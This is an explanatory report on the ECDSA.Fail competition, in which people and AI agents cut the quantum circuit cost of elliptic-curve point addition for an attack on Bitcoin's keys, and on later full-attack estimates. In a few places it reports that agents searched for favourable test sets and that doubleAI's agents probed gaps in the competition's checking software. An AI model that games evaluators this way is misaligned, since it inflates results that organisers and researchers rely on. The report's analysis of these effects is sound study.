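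Long and colleagues describe similar precautions among the more successful teams. When a circuit failed, these teams first determined whether the sum was wrong, a scratch qubit had not been cleared, or a sign had changed. They repaired the smallest faulty part before adjusting any settings. Without this diagnosis, an agent could use a lot of computing time looking for settings, or a test set, that happened to hide a basic design error.

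### From AlphaEvolve to open autoresearch

Language models had searched for better programs before. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy then popularised a more compact version called autoresearch. An autoresearch agent edits a program, tests it within a fixed budget, keeps the change if the result improves, and starts again. The company Hyperspace AI extended this loop to a network of computers whose agents shared their results.

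The organisers of ECDSA.Fail modelled it on Karpathy's autoresearch project. According to Loop Daily (2026), a digest of posts on X, JT Rose of the team behind the platform described the weekend experiment at Eigen Labs that preceded the competition as a "multiplayer version" of autoresearch. Rose said the experiment came within a factor of two of Google's result. That would fit the competition's baseline if Rose was comparing qubits and gates separately, because the baseline had 1.9 times as many of each as Google's low-gate circuit.

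Open autoresearch differs from AlphaEvolve mainly in who takes part. One organisation runs AlphaEvolve and controls the search, whereas the entrants to ECDSA.Fail often didn't know one another and used their own models and methods. Volunteers had collaborated on hard problems before, for example in Foldit, an online game about protein structure, but they had no agents that could read everyone's code and build on it overnight.

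In *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation names ECDSA.Fail as a forerunner of its better.codes challenge. It argues that no single setup of agents is best for an open problem, so many independent setups will make faster progress than any one team. The history of the ECDSA.Fail leaderboard gives this some support. Long and colleagues found that when progress stalled, the next advance often came from someone other than the author of the previous one, and sometimes from a newcomer.

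One team can move quickly if others have published their work. In August 2026, the company doubleAI announced that its system, WarpSpeed, had produced a circuit with a lower score than any then on the leaderboard. According to the newsletter Quantum Zeitgeist, the company did not enter the circuit because doing so would have made the design public. doubleAI had access to the leaderboard's circuits and notes, but the other participants could learn little from its secret design.

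Both challenges depend on automatic checking. According to Loop Daily's paraphrase, Justin Drake, an organiser of ECDSA.Fail, said that the program Google wrote to prove its secret circuit existed turned out to be an ideal source of feedback for AI. An agent can try thousands of bad ideas if a program rejects them quickly and with little computation. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* cautions that such evaluations cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, so good results may not carry over to research where even the goal is unclear.

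How thoroughly a competition checks entries also affects what agents look for. Entries to better.codes are mathematical proofs, and a proof checker accepts one only if every step is valid. ECDSA.Fail tests entries on a sample of inputs, so some entrants and their agents searched for favourable samples. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that doubleAI's agents also examined the competition's checking software and found gaps in it.

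### What the accepted changes were

The table gives the full results of Long and colleagues' audit of 400 accepted entries, which sorted each entry by its main change.

| Main change | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed or shortened unneeded operations | 244 | 61.0% |
| Reallocated scratch qubits or other storage | 50 | 12.5% |
| Cleared scratch qubits by measurement | 22 | 5.5% |
| Used values known in advance | 19 | 4.8% |
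| Replaced an operation with a cheaper equivalent | 14 | 3.5% |
| Merged neighbouring operations | 12 | 3.0% |
| Processed bits or steps in blocks | 8 | 2.0% |
| Encoded data more compactly | 7 | 1.8% |
| Substituted one algorithm for another | 2 | 0.5% |
| Searched for a favourable test set | 19 | 4.8% |
| Made no material change | 3 | 0.8% |

The largest category, with 244 entries, consists mostly of trimming. In 149 of them, the entrant narrowed a comparison or other arithmetic to the bits that seemed to matter. Another 37 adjusted a number of rounds or a threshold, and 37 cut carries short. Only 21 removed gates that cancelled each other or had no effect. More than half of all entries therefore changed how many bits or rounds some part of the circuit handled. Agents are well suited to this work because they can try one value after another and test each one with the evaluator.

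These counts don't measure how much each kind of change lowered the score, and many gains were tiny. According to doubleAI, the median improvement on the leaderboard in the month before its announcement was about 0.05%. Four hundred improvements of that size would lower the score by 18%, far less than the 86% reduction the competition achieved.

The timing also suggests that a few large changes produced most of the improvement. According to foxhop's log, the leading circuit on 8 June had 1,309 qubits and about 1.5 million Toffoli gates, for a score of 1.968 billion. The score had fallen from 10.75 billion in nine days, which is about 95% of its total fall up to the cutoff. In the remaining seven weeks it fell a further 24% from that level, largely through the small trims that make up most of the table. That was still a substantial gain for a circuit already well ahead of Google's.

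The table also leaves out the work done before the competition opened. The project's history contains 882 earlier code changes, and Long and colleagues say most of the techniques first appeared there. The classification therefore shows how participants refined the circuit in public, but readers can't use it to trace which person or agent invented a technique.

### The connection that agents missed

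The competition's most important idea, the record-and-replay method of division, is also the best example of something the agents did not invent. Khattar and colleagues had published it in October 2025 for an algorithm unrelated to elliptic curves. Gidney, who helped write that paper, explains that much of the work in both problems is multiplying two quantum numbers and storing the result in place of one of them. A method that saves memory in one therefore saves memory in the other.

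By the time ECDSA.Fail opened, the method had been public for more than seven months. Google's March paper had also shown that a much smaller circuit existed and roughly how many qubits it used per bit of the prime. Yet Long and colleagues found no sign in the competition's records that an agent had made the connection independently. Entries that used record and replay appeared only after Schrottenloher published his version for elliptic curves in early June.

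Long and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The models may not have been capable of it, or participants may not have had them search enough. The two problems use different terminology, so a search for work on elliptic curves could easily miss a paper about polynomials and constraints. The competition also had few participants in its first days, and nobody had yet built good tools for searching the literature of neighbouring fields. The records aren't enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

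A human expert supplied the key idea, but this is weak evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could not have found it, mainly because the test was so short. Schrottenloher's paper came out two days after the competition opened, so the public entrants had almost no time to find the connection themselves. He was already a specialist in these circuits, and he had two months after Google's announcement to find it. Few people had made the connection either. Apart from Google's own group, he was the first to publish a circuit of this kind.

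Agents quickly used the idea once it was available. By 4 June, according to a post in Loop Daily, the leading entry was 13.3% below Google's score. The 8 June circuit scored 27% below the better of Schrottenloher's two circuits, although it had the easier task of adding a classically known point. Adapting one of Schrottenloher's arithmetic routines also cut the Toffoli gates in Foxhop, which was far behind the leader, by 26%. Schrottenloher had released his code as well as his paper, which made the adaptation easier, but improving on another researcher's design within a week is still fast for this field, where improved estimates had often been years apart.

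Agents later helped to combine ideas from separate papers, so the connection missed in June was not a lasting limit on what teams of people and agents could do. Long and colleagues' clearest example is a new division method that appeared after the data cutoff, in which a participant and agents combined record and replay with an older method for finding common divisors.

### A smaller model that stopped improving

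At least one participant tried to replace the general-purpose agents with a specialised model. The participant used the evaluator to collect small pieces of circuit that were correct and needed few resources, then trained a smaller model on them. The model improved at first and then plateaued. A larger model, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and longer reasoning did not improve the results further.

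Long and colleagues suggest that for this task, access to tools and repeated feedback from the evaluator may matter more than the size of a model trained to reproduce a fixed procedure. This is plausible because a model that learns from existing good circuits has no obvious way to discover a different design. But their evidence is one unsuccessful attempt, and they give no model sizes or scores for it. Specially trained systems have succeeded on related problems. For example, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found faster ways to multiply matrices, and a later version reduced the number of resource-intensive gates in quantum circuits.

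### How much credit the agents deserve

Early accounts of the competition credited amateurs with AI agents for lowering the estimate for an attack on Bitcoin. Loop Daily's introduction describes a teenager with a $200 Codex subscription who helped beat the best published circuit, but a few lines later the person with that subscription is a 23-year-old undergraduate. Loop Daily reports that he had no training in quantum computing, left an agent running overnight on a laptop, and halved the best published figure. This may be the twofold improvement that Coinlive attributes to Gautham Anant, one of the competition's organisers.

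There is better evidence that agents let people contribute without a background in the subject. Drake reported, again through Loop Daily, that several non-experts had submitted valid improvements within days. The two doubleAI researchers who worked on WarpSpeed's circuit say they lacked deep expertise in quantum computing and relied on the system to do the work. Agents can evidently supply much of the specialist skill needed to improve such a circuit, at least when they have strong public designs to learn from.

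The people behind the competition's largest steps were a more varied group. Long and colleagues name six who made particularly important contributions with their agents: Theodore Pender, BitWonka, Bartosz Naskręcki, Joe Doyle, Matt Zweil and Gajesh Naik. Naskręcki works at two Polish universities, Doyle at Trail of Bits, Pender at the Starknet Foundation, which supports a blockchain network, and Naik at Eigen Labs. So several of them had relevant professional experience, and it is hard to say how much their agents would have achieved under someone else's direction.

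Nobody ran the experiment that would show how much the agents contributed. It would need similar teams, some with agents and some without, starting from the same circuit with the same budget. In ECDSA.Fail, participants chose their own tools, starting points and goals, and some could afford far more computing than others. The tools and the public circuits that everyone started from also changed during the eight weeks. A team that adopted a new model in July and then set a record may have owed its success to the model, to a rival's circuit from the day before, or to its own experience.

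There is also no full count of attempts. The competition accepted about half of its 826 submissions, but participants submitted only what had already done well in their own tests. Foxhop's experiments, for instance, ran on private machines, and the plan was to convert a circuit to the competition's format only once it was final and validated. Without records of the discarded attempts, the prompts and the hours of work, no one can calculate how often agents succeeded or how much time and money each success took.

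Long and colleagues call an improvement "agent-identified" if someone found, adapted, combined or developed it while working with agents. The label doesn't mean that a model invented the improvement by itself or that the improvement was new. It would cover a technique that an agent found in a twenty-year-old paper and fitted into the circuit, or one that a person suggested and an agent made to work. Long and colleagues conclude that people supplied most of the direction and the main architectural ideas, while agents did most of the building, testing and refining and occasionally contributed a structural idea of their own.

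This division of labour fits the known facts and gives the agents a large share of the work. Specialists working by hand would have needed a long time to make hundreds of small changes to a circuit with more than a million gates, where each change could introduce errors in the sums, the scratch qubits or the signs. Schrottenloher's circuits show what one expert could publish in two months. The competition's participants and agents then reduced the product of qubits and gates by a further 45% in eight weeks, on a somewhat easier task. People would probably have achieved some of that reduction without agents, since more than 100 were interested and the design was open, but they are unlikely to have done it as fast.

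The competition's records are even less useful for comparing AI models. Each accepted entry lists the model the entrant reports using, but Long and colleagues publish no totals by model. Such totals would partly reflect which products were popular, and one name per entry would not show how a team divided the work among several models.

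## The September 2026 paper and how far its comparison with Google holds

Long and colleagues posted their paper on 9 September 2026, about six weeks after the data cutoff. In the abstract, they report that the competition's score fell by 86% and ended more than 50% below that of Google's low-gate circuit. Both figures are correct, but the first starts from the competition's own baseline, and the second compares circuits that do slightly different jobs. When the competition's circuit does the same job as Google's, its score is about a third lower than Google's.

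### The authors and the headlines

The paper has 36 named authors, most of whom competed. Long, who led the writing, is chief technology officer of Theta Labs, a blockchain company. Five of the others work at Eigen Labs, three at the Starknet Foundation, and four at StarkWare, which develops proof systems for blockchains. Very few of the 36 list a university or academic laboratory.

Many of these employers depend on blockchains that use ECDSA signatures, so they have good reason to want a sound estimate. As organisers and entrants, the authors also had reason to present the competition as a success. Anyone can check the circuit sizes, but the choice of comparison affects how large the improvement looks.

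The Block reported on the paper on 10 September with a careful headline saying that researchers had halved a benchmark for one key operation in an attack. The article gives both percentages and repeats the warning that Google used different interfaces and accounting conventions. It doesn't mention the version of the circuit that performs the same task as Google's, so readers couldn't tell how much these differences mattered.

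Eli Ben-Sasson, StarkWare's chief executive, went further in the same article, describing the result as "cutting the cost of breaking Bitcoin's cryptography in half, in two months" and arguing that forecasts of Q-Day should move closer too. But the competition measured one point addition, not a whole attack. Its entrants spent part of the two months catching up with Google, and some of the halving came from the easier task.

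### Why a known addend makes the task easier

Because the addend is known in the competition, the control electronics can skip operations wherever one of its bits is zero. An ordinary computer can also compute related values in advance, such as three times the addend's x-coordinate, which the circuit uses partway through the addition.

An attack with windowed addition loses these advantages. On the small curve modulo 17, for example, with windows of two bits instead of 16, the table for the base point (1, 5) has four entries: the point at infinity, (1, 5), (2, 10) and (5, 9). The window's two qubits are in superposition, so the circuit has to add all four entries at once, each in its own branch.

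The y-coordinates 5 and 10 are 0101 and 1010 in binary. They differ in every bit, so a circuit that handles both can't skip the operation for any of the four. Three times the x-coordinate is 3 in one branch, 6 in another and 15 in a third, so the quantum circuit has to calculate it.

The competition's evaluator skips the point at infinity, but an attack circuit must handle it separately. The circuit has to add this point whenever all the bits in a window are zero, which will happen in some branches.

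### What it took to restore the quantum choice

Long and colleagues adapted the leading 1,151-qubit circuit to this harder task. The adapted circuit uses 16 qubits of the secret exponent to select one of 65,536 points from a table. It looks up the point's coordinates each time it needs them and clears them right after. In branches where those 16 qubits are all zero, it leaves the accumulator unchanged.

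A point addition needs the addend only at the start, briefly in the middle and at the end. The division and multiplication stages, which are long and use the most memory, run without it. The peak therefore rises by only 11 qubits, to 1,162, whereas holding both of the addend's coordinates throughout would take 512 qubits.

The Toffoli gate count rises more, from 1,299,453 to 1,684,161, or 29.6%. The 384,708 extra gates are almost twice the 196,608 that the 28-addition rule allows for table lookups. Long and colleagues used that allowance to estimate how the resources for a whole attack fell during the competition. For the leading circuit, the rule gives a product of qubits and gates of about 49 billion, while the measured counts of the adapted circuit give about 55 billion, or 12% more.

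The adapted circuit also contains 23 times as many operations in total. Most of the additional operations are measurements, operations that depend on measurement results, and simple gates that write table entries into qubits. These are outside the Toffoli count, and the competition's score excludes them for every circuit, but Long and colleagues warn that they could be significant on some machines.

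### How much of the lead remains

With a small correction for errors, the adapted circuit scores 1.961 billion, 31% more than the original. The table compares the two versions with the baseline and Google's low-gate circuit.

| Circuits compared | Competition's score | Other score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and the competition's baseline | 1.496 billion | 10.75 billion | 86% |
| Original and Google's published limits | 1.496 billion | 2.99 billion | 50% |
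| Adapted and Google's published limits | 1.961 billion | 2.99 billion | 34% |
| Adapted and Google's limits plus lookups | 1.961 billion | 3.31 billion | 41% |

The adapted circuit's count includes its table lookups, but Google's published limits for a point addition don't, which puts the competition at a disadvantage. The last row corrects for this by adding the lookups and the 16 window qubits to Google's figures, which raises Google's product to 3.31 billion. In their comparison, Long and colleagues make this addition for Schrottenloher's circuits but leave Google's figures as published.

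Google's hidden circuit may be somewhat smaller than its published limits, which would make the reduction smaller. If the circuit's true product were 10% below the limit, the reduction would be about a third, even with lookups on both sides. A third is therefore a cautious estimate, and two-fifths is the most that the published figures support.

The comparison with Schrottenloher is firmer because his design is public. With lookups, his low-gate circuit has a product of 3.01 billion, and the adapted circuit's product is 35% lower. This supports the estimate of about a third without relying on anything Google kept secret.

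The adapted circuit uses fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than any of the four circuits that Google and Schrottenloher described. Long and colleagues don't claim that it dominates them, which would mean doing the same job with less of both, because the circuits differ in how often they make errors and the groups count resources differently. Google's low-qubit circuit needs at most 1,175 qubits, only 13 more than the adapted circuit, so the adapted circuit's advantage over it is almost entirely in gates.

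These counts also allow a rough check of Ben-Sasson's claim about the whole attack. Twenty-eight additions with the adapted circuit would take about 47 million Toffoli gates, 27% fewer than the 64 million for Google's low-gate circuit under the 28-addition rule. The number of logical qubits would fall by 19%, from 1,441 to 1,162. Both reductions are substantial, but less than half.

### How often the circuits are wrong

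Entrants could search for favourable test sets, so Long and colleagues measured error rates by running the original and adapted circuits on the same 100,000 random inputs, chosen independently of the circuits. A test failed if the sum was wrong, a scratch qubit was not clear or a sign had changed.

The original circuit failed on 192 inputs (0.192%) and the adapted one on 191 (0.191%). Both circuits failed on 162 inputs, only the original failed on another 30, and only the adapted one failed on another 29. The lookups therefore caused no increase in the failure rate that a test of this size could detect.

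Most of the failures probably come from arithmetic that entrants had shortened by cutting comparisons, carries and corrections to fewer bits. Others occur because the circuit runs Euclid's algorithm for a fixed 261 steps, and about 1 input in 35,000 needs more. Each addition uses the algorithm on two different numbers, so this should account for about six failures in 100,000. The other 186 or so must come mainly from the shortened arithmetic.

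Schrottenloher reports an error rate of at most about 1 in 10,000 for his circuits. The competition's circuit makes errors at least 19 times as often, so some of its reduction in gates comes from allowing more errors. The proof for Google's circuits shows only that they are correct on at least 99% of inputs, so their actual error rates could be much lower than 1%.

When Long and colleagues divide a score by the circuit's success rate, they treat each addition as if one could check it and repeat it after a failure. This is a reasonable way to compare circuits, but it doesn't describe an attack. The circuit gives no signal when it fails, and in a superposition it fails in some branches and succeeds in others. An attacker would discover the failure only at the end, when the recovered key didn't match the public key, and would have to run the whole computation again.

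### Why small errors matter more over 28 additions

An error in any of the 28 additions leaves the wrong point in the accumulator, and later additions build on it. If each addition goes wrong in a different 0.192% of the branches, up to 28 × 0.192%, or 5.4%, are wrong at the end. According to Babbush and colleagues, a superposition with 1% of its points wrong makes Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time. By the same reasoning, the whole attack would fail at most 5.4% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need about 1/(1 − 0.054) = 1.057 runs on average, or 5.7% more work.

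For a circuit with Schrottenloher's error rate, the extra work is only about 0.3%. Allowing for errors over a whole attack therefore reduces the adapted circuit's lead over his low-gate circuit from 35% to about 32%.

A difference of this size hardly affects the overall result, but it can cancel a small improvement. Suppose an entrant shortens a comparison and lowers the score by 0.05%, the median gain on the leaderboard in the month before doubleAI's announcement, but the new circuit fails on two more inputs in every 100,000. For a single addition, the extra failures add only 0.002% to the expected work, so the change is still worthwhile. Over 28 additions they add about 0.056%, which is more than the reduction in the score, so an attack using the leaderboard's new best circuit would need slightly more work than before.

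This effect helps to explain why some small improvements shrank or reversed when Long and colleagues re-tested 42 circuits on 50,000 inputs and adjusted the results for a whole attack. To avoid favouring circuits that performed well, they had taken every tenth accepted circuit, plus the last one before they stopped on 20 July. The long-term fall remained because the savings from large design changes far outweighed the effect of the added errors.

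The test uses too few inputs to measure the smallest improvements individually. A circuit that is wrong on 0.19% of inputs fails on about 95 of 50,000, and chance typically shifts that number by about ten. Over 28 additions, a shift of ten failures changes the estimated work by more than 0.5%, about ten times the median gain. Testing every circuit on the same inputs reduces this noise but does not eliminate it.

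The adjustment for a whole attack also counts only wrong sums. It leaves out scratch qubits that the circuit failed to clear and signs that it failed to correct, although the researchers recorded both. It assumes that a circuit fails as often in an attack as it does on random inputs with a known addend. Long and colleagues present the adjustment as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much errors could change the result, and not as an estimate of how often an attack would fail.

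### What the paper leaves open

The adapted circuit performs a single addition. A complete attack would need 28 additions in succession, with a different table for each window, followed by the Fourier transform and the classical calculation that turns measurements into a key. Long and colleagues leave this for future work. They ran sequences of four calls to check that each left its workspace clean, but with tables of at most 32 entries instead of 65,536.

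Long and colleagues also haven't simulated the adapted circuit on a superposition of table entries. Their tests follow one entry at a time, as the competition's evaluator does. Testing this way is enough only if the circuit handles every entry correctly. The tests cover a sample of entries and points, and the arithmetic is known to fail on about 1 input in 520. The researchers have measured this error rate but haven't proved an upper limit for it.

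There is less evidence for the competition's other circuits. Nobody has shown that the 825-qubit circuit can take its addend from a table, and Long and colleagues list this as separate work that would need its own tests. The circuit's qubit count is therefore not directly comparable with the 1,175 qubits of Google's low-qubit circuit.

The paper gives no physical qubit count or running time for an attack. It presents its results as positions on a competition leaderboard, not as validated estimates for an error-corrected machine.

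Long and colleagues respond to the concern about the easier task by saying that the known addend was an "interface convenience" and not a fundamental barrier. The adapted version of the leading circuit is good evidence for this, since measurements show that it keeps about two-thirds of the original's lead over Google's published score. Their claim is still a prediction for circuits that nobody has adapted.

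They also say, fairly, that their work refines the estimate for one bottleneck and doesn't let anyone break secp256k1. If the 28 additions fit together as expected, most of the saving in one of them should carry over to the whole computation.

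## Further reductions since the data cutoff, July to December 2026

The competition stayed open after the data cutoff of 26 July 2026. By mid-November its best score had fallen another 41% to about 887 million, 92% below the original baseline, according to figures in Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* In the same months, outside research teams published estimates for complete attacks, which the competition did not cover.

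### Division without full-size comparisons

By 9 September, when the paper on the competition appeared, a new entry had lowered the score to 1.259 billion. Its circuit used 1,321 logical qubits and an average of 952,707 Toffoli gates. Long and colleagues describe it as the first reported circuit to average fewer than a million Toffoli gates. It used 170 more qubits than the leader at the cutoff but 27% fewer Toffoli gates, so its score was 16% lower.

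The saving comes from a different way of running Euclid's algorithm. The record-and-replay circuits of July repeatedly checked which of two long numbers was larger and swapped them if necessary. This takes many gates, because the comparison covers many bits, the circuit must later clear the result, and the swap involves every bit of both numbers. The new circuit updates the two numbers in strict alternation, so it doesn't need this comparison. It chooses between adding and subtracting using only the last two bits of each number.

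Long and colleagues illustrate this with the inverse of 5 modulo 13, starting from the pair (13, 5). The circuit updates the second number, then the first, then the second again, and so on. If both numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 4, it replaces the number it is updating with half their sum. If the remainders differ, it subtracts the other number from the one it is updating and halves the result. Here 13 and 5 both leave a remainder of 1, so 5 becomes (5 + 13)/2 = 9. Then 13 becomes (13 + 9)/2 = 11. Now 9 leaves a remainder of 1 and 11 leaves 3, so 9 becomes (9 − 11)/2 = −1. The whole sequence is:

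(13, 5) → (13, 9) → (11, 9) → (11, −1) → (5, −1) → (5, −3) → (1, −3) → (1, −1)

The record needs only one bit per step, to show whether the circuit added or subtracted. The replay starts from (0, 1) and repeats those choices modulo 13, where halving means multiplying by 7. The pair becomes (0, 7), (10, 7), (10, 5), (1, 5), (1, 2), (8, 2) and then (8, 5). The first number in the original sequence ended at 1, so its counterpart, 8, is the inverse of 5. The other number ended at −1, so its counterpart is −8, or 5 modulo 13.

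The rule based on remainders makes each new number odd, so the next step can follow the same pattern. If the number to invert is even, the circuit first subtracts the prime to make it odd. Once both numbers are 1 or −1, further steps leave them unchanged, so the circuit can run a fixed 704 steps without changing the results in branches that finish early. Its record takes 704 qubits, compared with 609 for July's packed record, but each step is much simpler.

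To isolate the effect of the new division method, Long and colleagues compared it with the old one in circuits that used the same squaring method and had no automatic clean-up afterwards. The new method used 340,442 fewer gates and 171 more qubits.

They also built a version that takes its addend from a table, as a full attack requires, and repaired failures on special inputs, such as those with a slope of zero. The repaired circuit has 1,419 qubits and an average of 1.356 million Toffoli gates. It made no errors on 100,000 fresh inputs, whereas the adapted July circuit had failed on 191 of 100,000. This suggests an error rate below about 0.003%, but the circuit is still not correct on every input. Long and colleagues give examples of inputs that need more steps or longer registers than the circuit provides.

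### Combining known methods with AI

A participant and AI agents created the new division method by combining two known ideas. One was record and replay, and the other was a technique from classical programming that finds common divisors by testing the last bits of numbers. Their circuit updates the numbers in a fixed order and records one bit per step. Long and colleagues do not try to separate the agents' contribution from the participant's.

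A project outside the competition gives clearer evidence of what language models can find. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, October 2026) describes a search in which models propose circuits and a separate program checks and scores them. Researchers from Harvard and Anthropic applied the search to eight tasks. In seven, it found circuits with significantly fewer qubits and Toffoli gates than the best previously known.

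The eighth task was modular inversion, the main part of division in a point addition. The search found a new design that substantially improved the trade-off between qubits and gates. The design is based on divsteps, a classical method that had been impractical for reversible circuits. The researchers still chose the tasks and built the checks. According to Guang and colleagues, a complete point-addition circuit from this project failed on four of 100,000 test inputs.

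### Circuits with fewer than 900 qubits

At the cutoff, the competition's lowest logical qubit count was 825. Luo and colleagues had just published a design for a complete attack with 835, in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (15 July 2026). Their design from three months earlier needed 1,333.

Much of the saving comes from reusing a register during division. When the circuit divides y by x, it writes the quotient into a spare register. This makes y redundant, because the circuit can recalculate it from x and the quotient. The circuit clears the register that held y by measuring it, and uses the space for the rest of the division. It later recalculates y to correct any signs that the measurement changed. A point addition therefore needs only three 256-qubit registers plus 67 other qubits.

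This circuit is exact, unlike the competition's circuits. Luo and colleagues proved that their version of Euclid's algorithm finishes within a fixed number of steps for every input. Their formula gives 1,620 steps for 256-bit numbers. Proos and Zalka had given a limit of 4.5 steps per bit, or 1,152 steps, but Luo and colleagues found that limit to be inaccurate.

The attack needs about 1.98 billion Toffoli gates, roughly 24 times as many as Google's low-qubit circuit. *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Gidney had expected an attack with so few qubits to need 100 times more gates than it did, and that he noted it does not use approximate arithmetic. Ivezic cautions that the paper describing the attack doesn't make clear whether the 835 qubits include all 16 that select a table entry, and that its tests do not prove that the full 256-bit circuit is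 correct.

This design uses ten more qubits than the competition's 825-qubit circuit but far fewer gates. By the leading term of Luo and colleagues' formula, one point addition takes about 69 million Toffoli gates, compared with 489 million for the competition's circuit. The competition's circuit also performs an easier task and isn't guaranteed to give a correct answer for every input. By 9 September another entry had reduced the competition's qubit count to 813. Long and colleagues don't give that entry's gate count, so it is unclear whether it also matched Luo and colleagues' design in gates.

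A more useful result followed on 14 October, when Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, reported a point-addition circuit with 893 logical qubits that stayed within Google's published Toffoli limit. Google's higher limit for one point addition is 2.7 million gates. At the cutoff, the competition's best circuit with fewer than 1,000 qubits had 980 and used 28.8 million gates, so the new circuit has 87 fewer qubits and less than a tenth of the gates.

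Long and colleagues had warned against treating the steep rise in gates below about 1,100 qubits as a fundamental limit. The 893-qubit circuit shows that they were right and that the rise reflected the designs entrants had developed by July.

### The claim of 25% fewer physical qubits

Ivezic also examines a claim that the 893-qubit circuit cuts the number of physical qubits by 25%. The circuit uses 24% fewer logical qubits than Google's low-qubit circuit, which uses 1,175. But the number of physical qubits would fall by the same percentage only if the whole machine shrank in proportion to the logical qubits it stores.

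Much of a quantum computer does work other than storage. In the neutral-atom machine of Cain and colleagues, for example, the memory takes only 4,350 of the 11,961 atoms, so shrinking it by a quarter would make the machine only 9% smaller if everything else stayed the same. The proportion would be different on Google's superconducting grid, but some of the qubits there also do other work.

The number of physical qubits per logical qubit can also change. Guang and colleagues explain that the product of logical qubits and Toffoli gates determines how often each logical qubit may fail, and therefore how much error correction it needs. If the 893-qubit circuit used as many Toffoli gates as Google's, the product would be 24% lower, so each logical qubit could fail about a third more often. This would make little difference to the hardware, because each increase in the size of the error-correcting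 code reduces failures by a large factor.

Taking the addend from a table would also add a few qubits, 11 for the leading July circuit. Together, these effects make 25% look closer to a best case than a typical saving. A firm figure would require a detailed layout for a particular machine.

### IonQ's estimate for a complete attack

In the same week as the competition's paper, a team at IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, published an estimate for the entire attack, *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026). The team started from Schrottenloher's open circuits and reduced the total to about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates. Several members, including Häner, Roetteler and Naehrig, had worked on the estimates of 2017 or 2020.

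IonQ's result is close to that of the competition's July circuit. For a whole attack, the adapted version of that circuit has a product of about 55 billion, while IonQ's product is 57 billion, with fewer gates and more qubits. IonQ also counts gates more conservatively, using the highest number observed in 100 runs of the point addition instead of an average.

The IonQ team also gives a rigorous lower bound on the chance of success, which the competition's circuits lack. Tests on random inputs measure only an average error rate, and the points that arise in a real attack are not random. A circuit could in principle do well in tests and badly on the points for a particular key. The IonQ design rules this out by adding a random offset to every table and random values to its approximate arithmetic, so that every point addition receives uniformly random inputs, whatever the key.

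As Guang and colleagues explain, the chance that a run succeeds is then at least

(√P − 2f)²

where P is the chance of success with perfect arithmetic and f is an upper limit on the chance of an arithmetic failure for any input. If P were 100% and f were 5%, for example, the guarantee would be (1 − 0.1)², or 81%. For IonQ's circuit, the guaranteed success rate is 55.3% per attempt, while a less strict estimate gives 86.1%. The guarantee still relies on tests of the arithmetic, but the team puts the chance that those tests were misleading at no more than 1 in 2^128.

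IonQ estimates that one attempt at the attack would take 25.7 days on 19,397 physical qubits, with a 63% chance of success. Repeating failed attempts would bring the average to about 41 days. Cain and colleagues' machine, which like IonQ's has not been built, would need fewer qubits (11,961 atoms) but take 264 days for one attempt.

Estimated times are very different for other hardware. On 30 October, *Could 30,000 Qubits Put Exposed Bitcoin Keys at Risk?* (Thompson, 2026) reported an estimate of about 30,000 specialised qubits and roughly an hour per key. The estimate is for hardware from Alice & Bob, a French company that develops cat qubits, which are built to suppress one of the two main types of error. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), from the same month, is mainly about RSA but also includes a circuit for secp256k1. That circuit uses 28 windowed additions and the record-and-replay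 method, which had transformed the competition and was now also used in estimates for other kinds of machine.

### A leaderboard circuit in a complete attack

In a paper dated 25 November 2026, Guang and colleagues built their attack on a competition entry by a participant called odinfree. That entry uses 1,227 logical qubits and an average of 722,917 Toffoli gates, for a score of 887 million. By 13 November, another entry had lowered the score by 0.03%.

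The circuit was easy to adapt to table lookups, because none of its Toffoli gates depends directly on the addend. With a more efficient way of reading tables, one complete addition takes 816,538 gates on 1,244 qubits. The adaptation added 13% to the gate count, compared with 30% for the July leader. In tests, the adapted circuit failed on 0.25% of inputs, a little more often than the July one.

Guang and colleagues count about 22.9 million Toffoli gates for a complete attack in the usual form. That is roughly a third of the 64 million for Google's low-gate circuit under the 28-addition rule. They do not estimate physical qubits or running times. The table compares their result with other estimates for a complete attack.

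| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per run | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, low-gate limits | March | 1,450 | 70 million | 102 billion |
| Luo and colleagues | July | 835 | 1.98 billion | 1,650 billion |
| IonQ | September | 1,457 | 39.3 million | 57 billion |
| Initio Intelligence, fewest qubits | by November | 1,380 | 28.2 million | 39 billion |
| Guang and colleagues, usual form | November | 1,244 | 22.9 million | 28 billion |
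| Guang and colleagues, split into 102 runs | November | 1,246 | 11.9 million | 15 billion |

The last row describes a different kind of attack, the main subject of the paper. An attacker using Shor's algorithm normally tries to find the whole key in one long run. The mathematician Martin Ekerå had shown how to use many shorter runs instead, each revealing part of the information, and combine the results on an ordinary computer. A shorter run leaves less time for errors, so the machine can be less reliable, but the 102 runs together take nearly nine times as much work as three attempts with IonQ's circuit.

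Guang and colleagues proved that splitting can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86 if it uses IonQ's arithmetic and the total work is no more than ten times that of those three attempts. Their largest run is 3.87 times smaller than IonQ's, and about half of this improvement comes from the leaderboard circuit and the better table reading. All 563 of their simulated key recoveries succeeded. The simulations used an ordinary computer to draw the results expected from a quantum computer, allowing for the measured error rate.

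AI agents also ran the search and built the circuits for this paper, under the researchers' direction. The team concludes that the largest remaining saving for its designs would come from point additions that need fewer resources.

### The argument for a floor near 512 qubits

Ivezic argued in *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper* (June 2026) that the qubit count was approaching a floor. A circuit that stores both 256-bit coordinates of a point in full needs 512 qubits to hold them, so better designs can reduce only the additional working space. By this count, the 813-qubit circuit uses 301 working qubits and the November leader uses 715.

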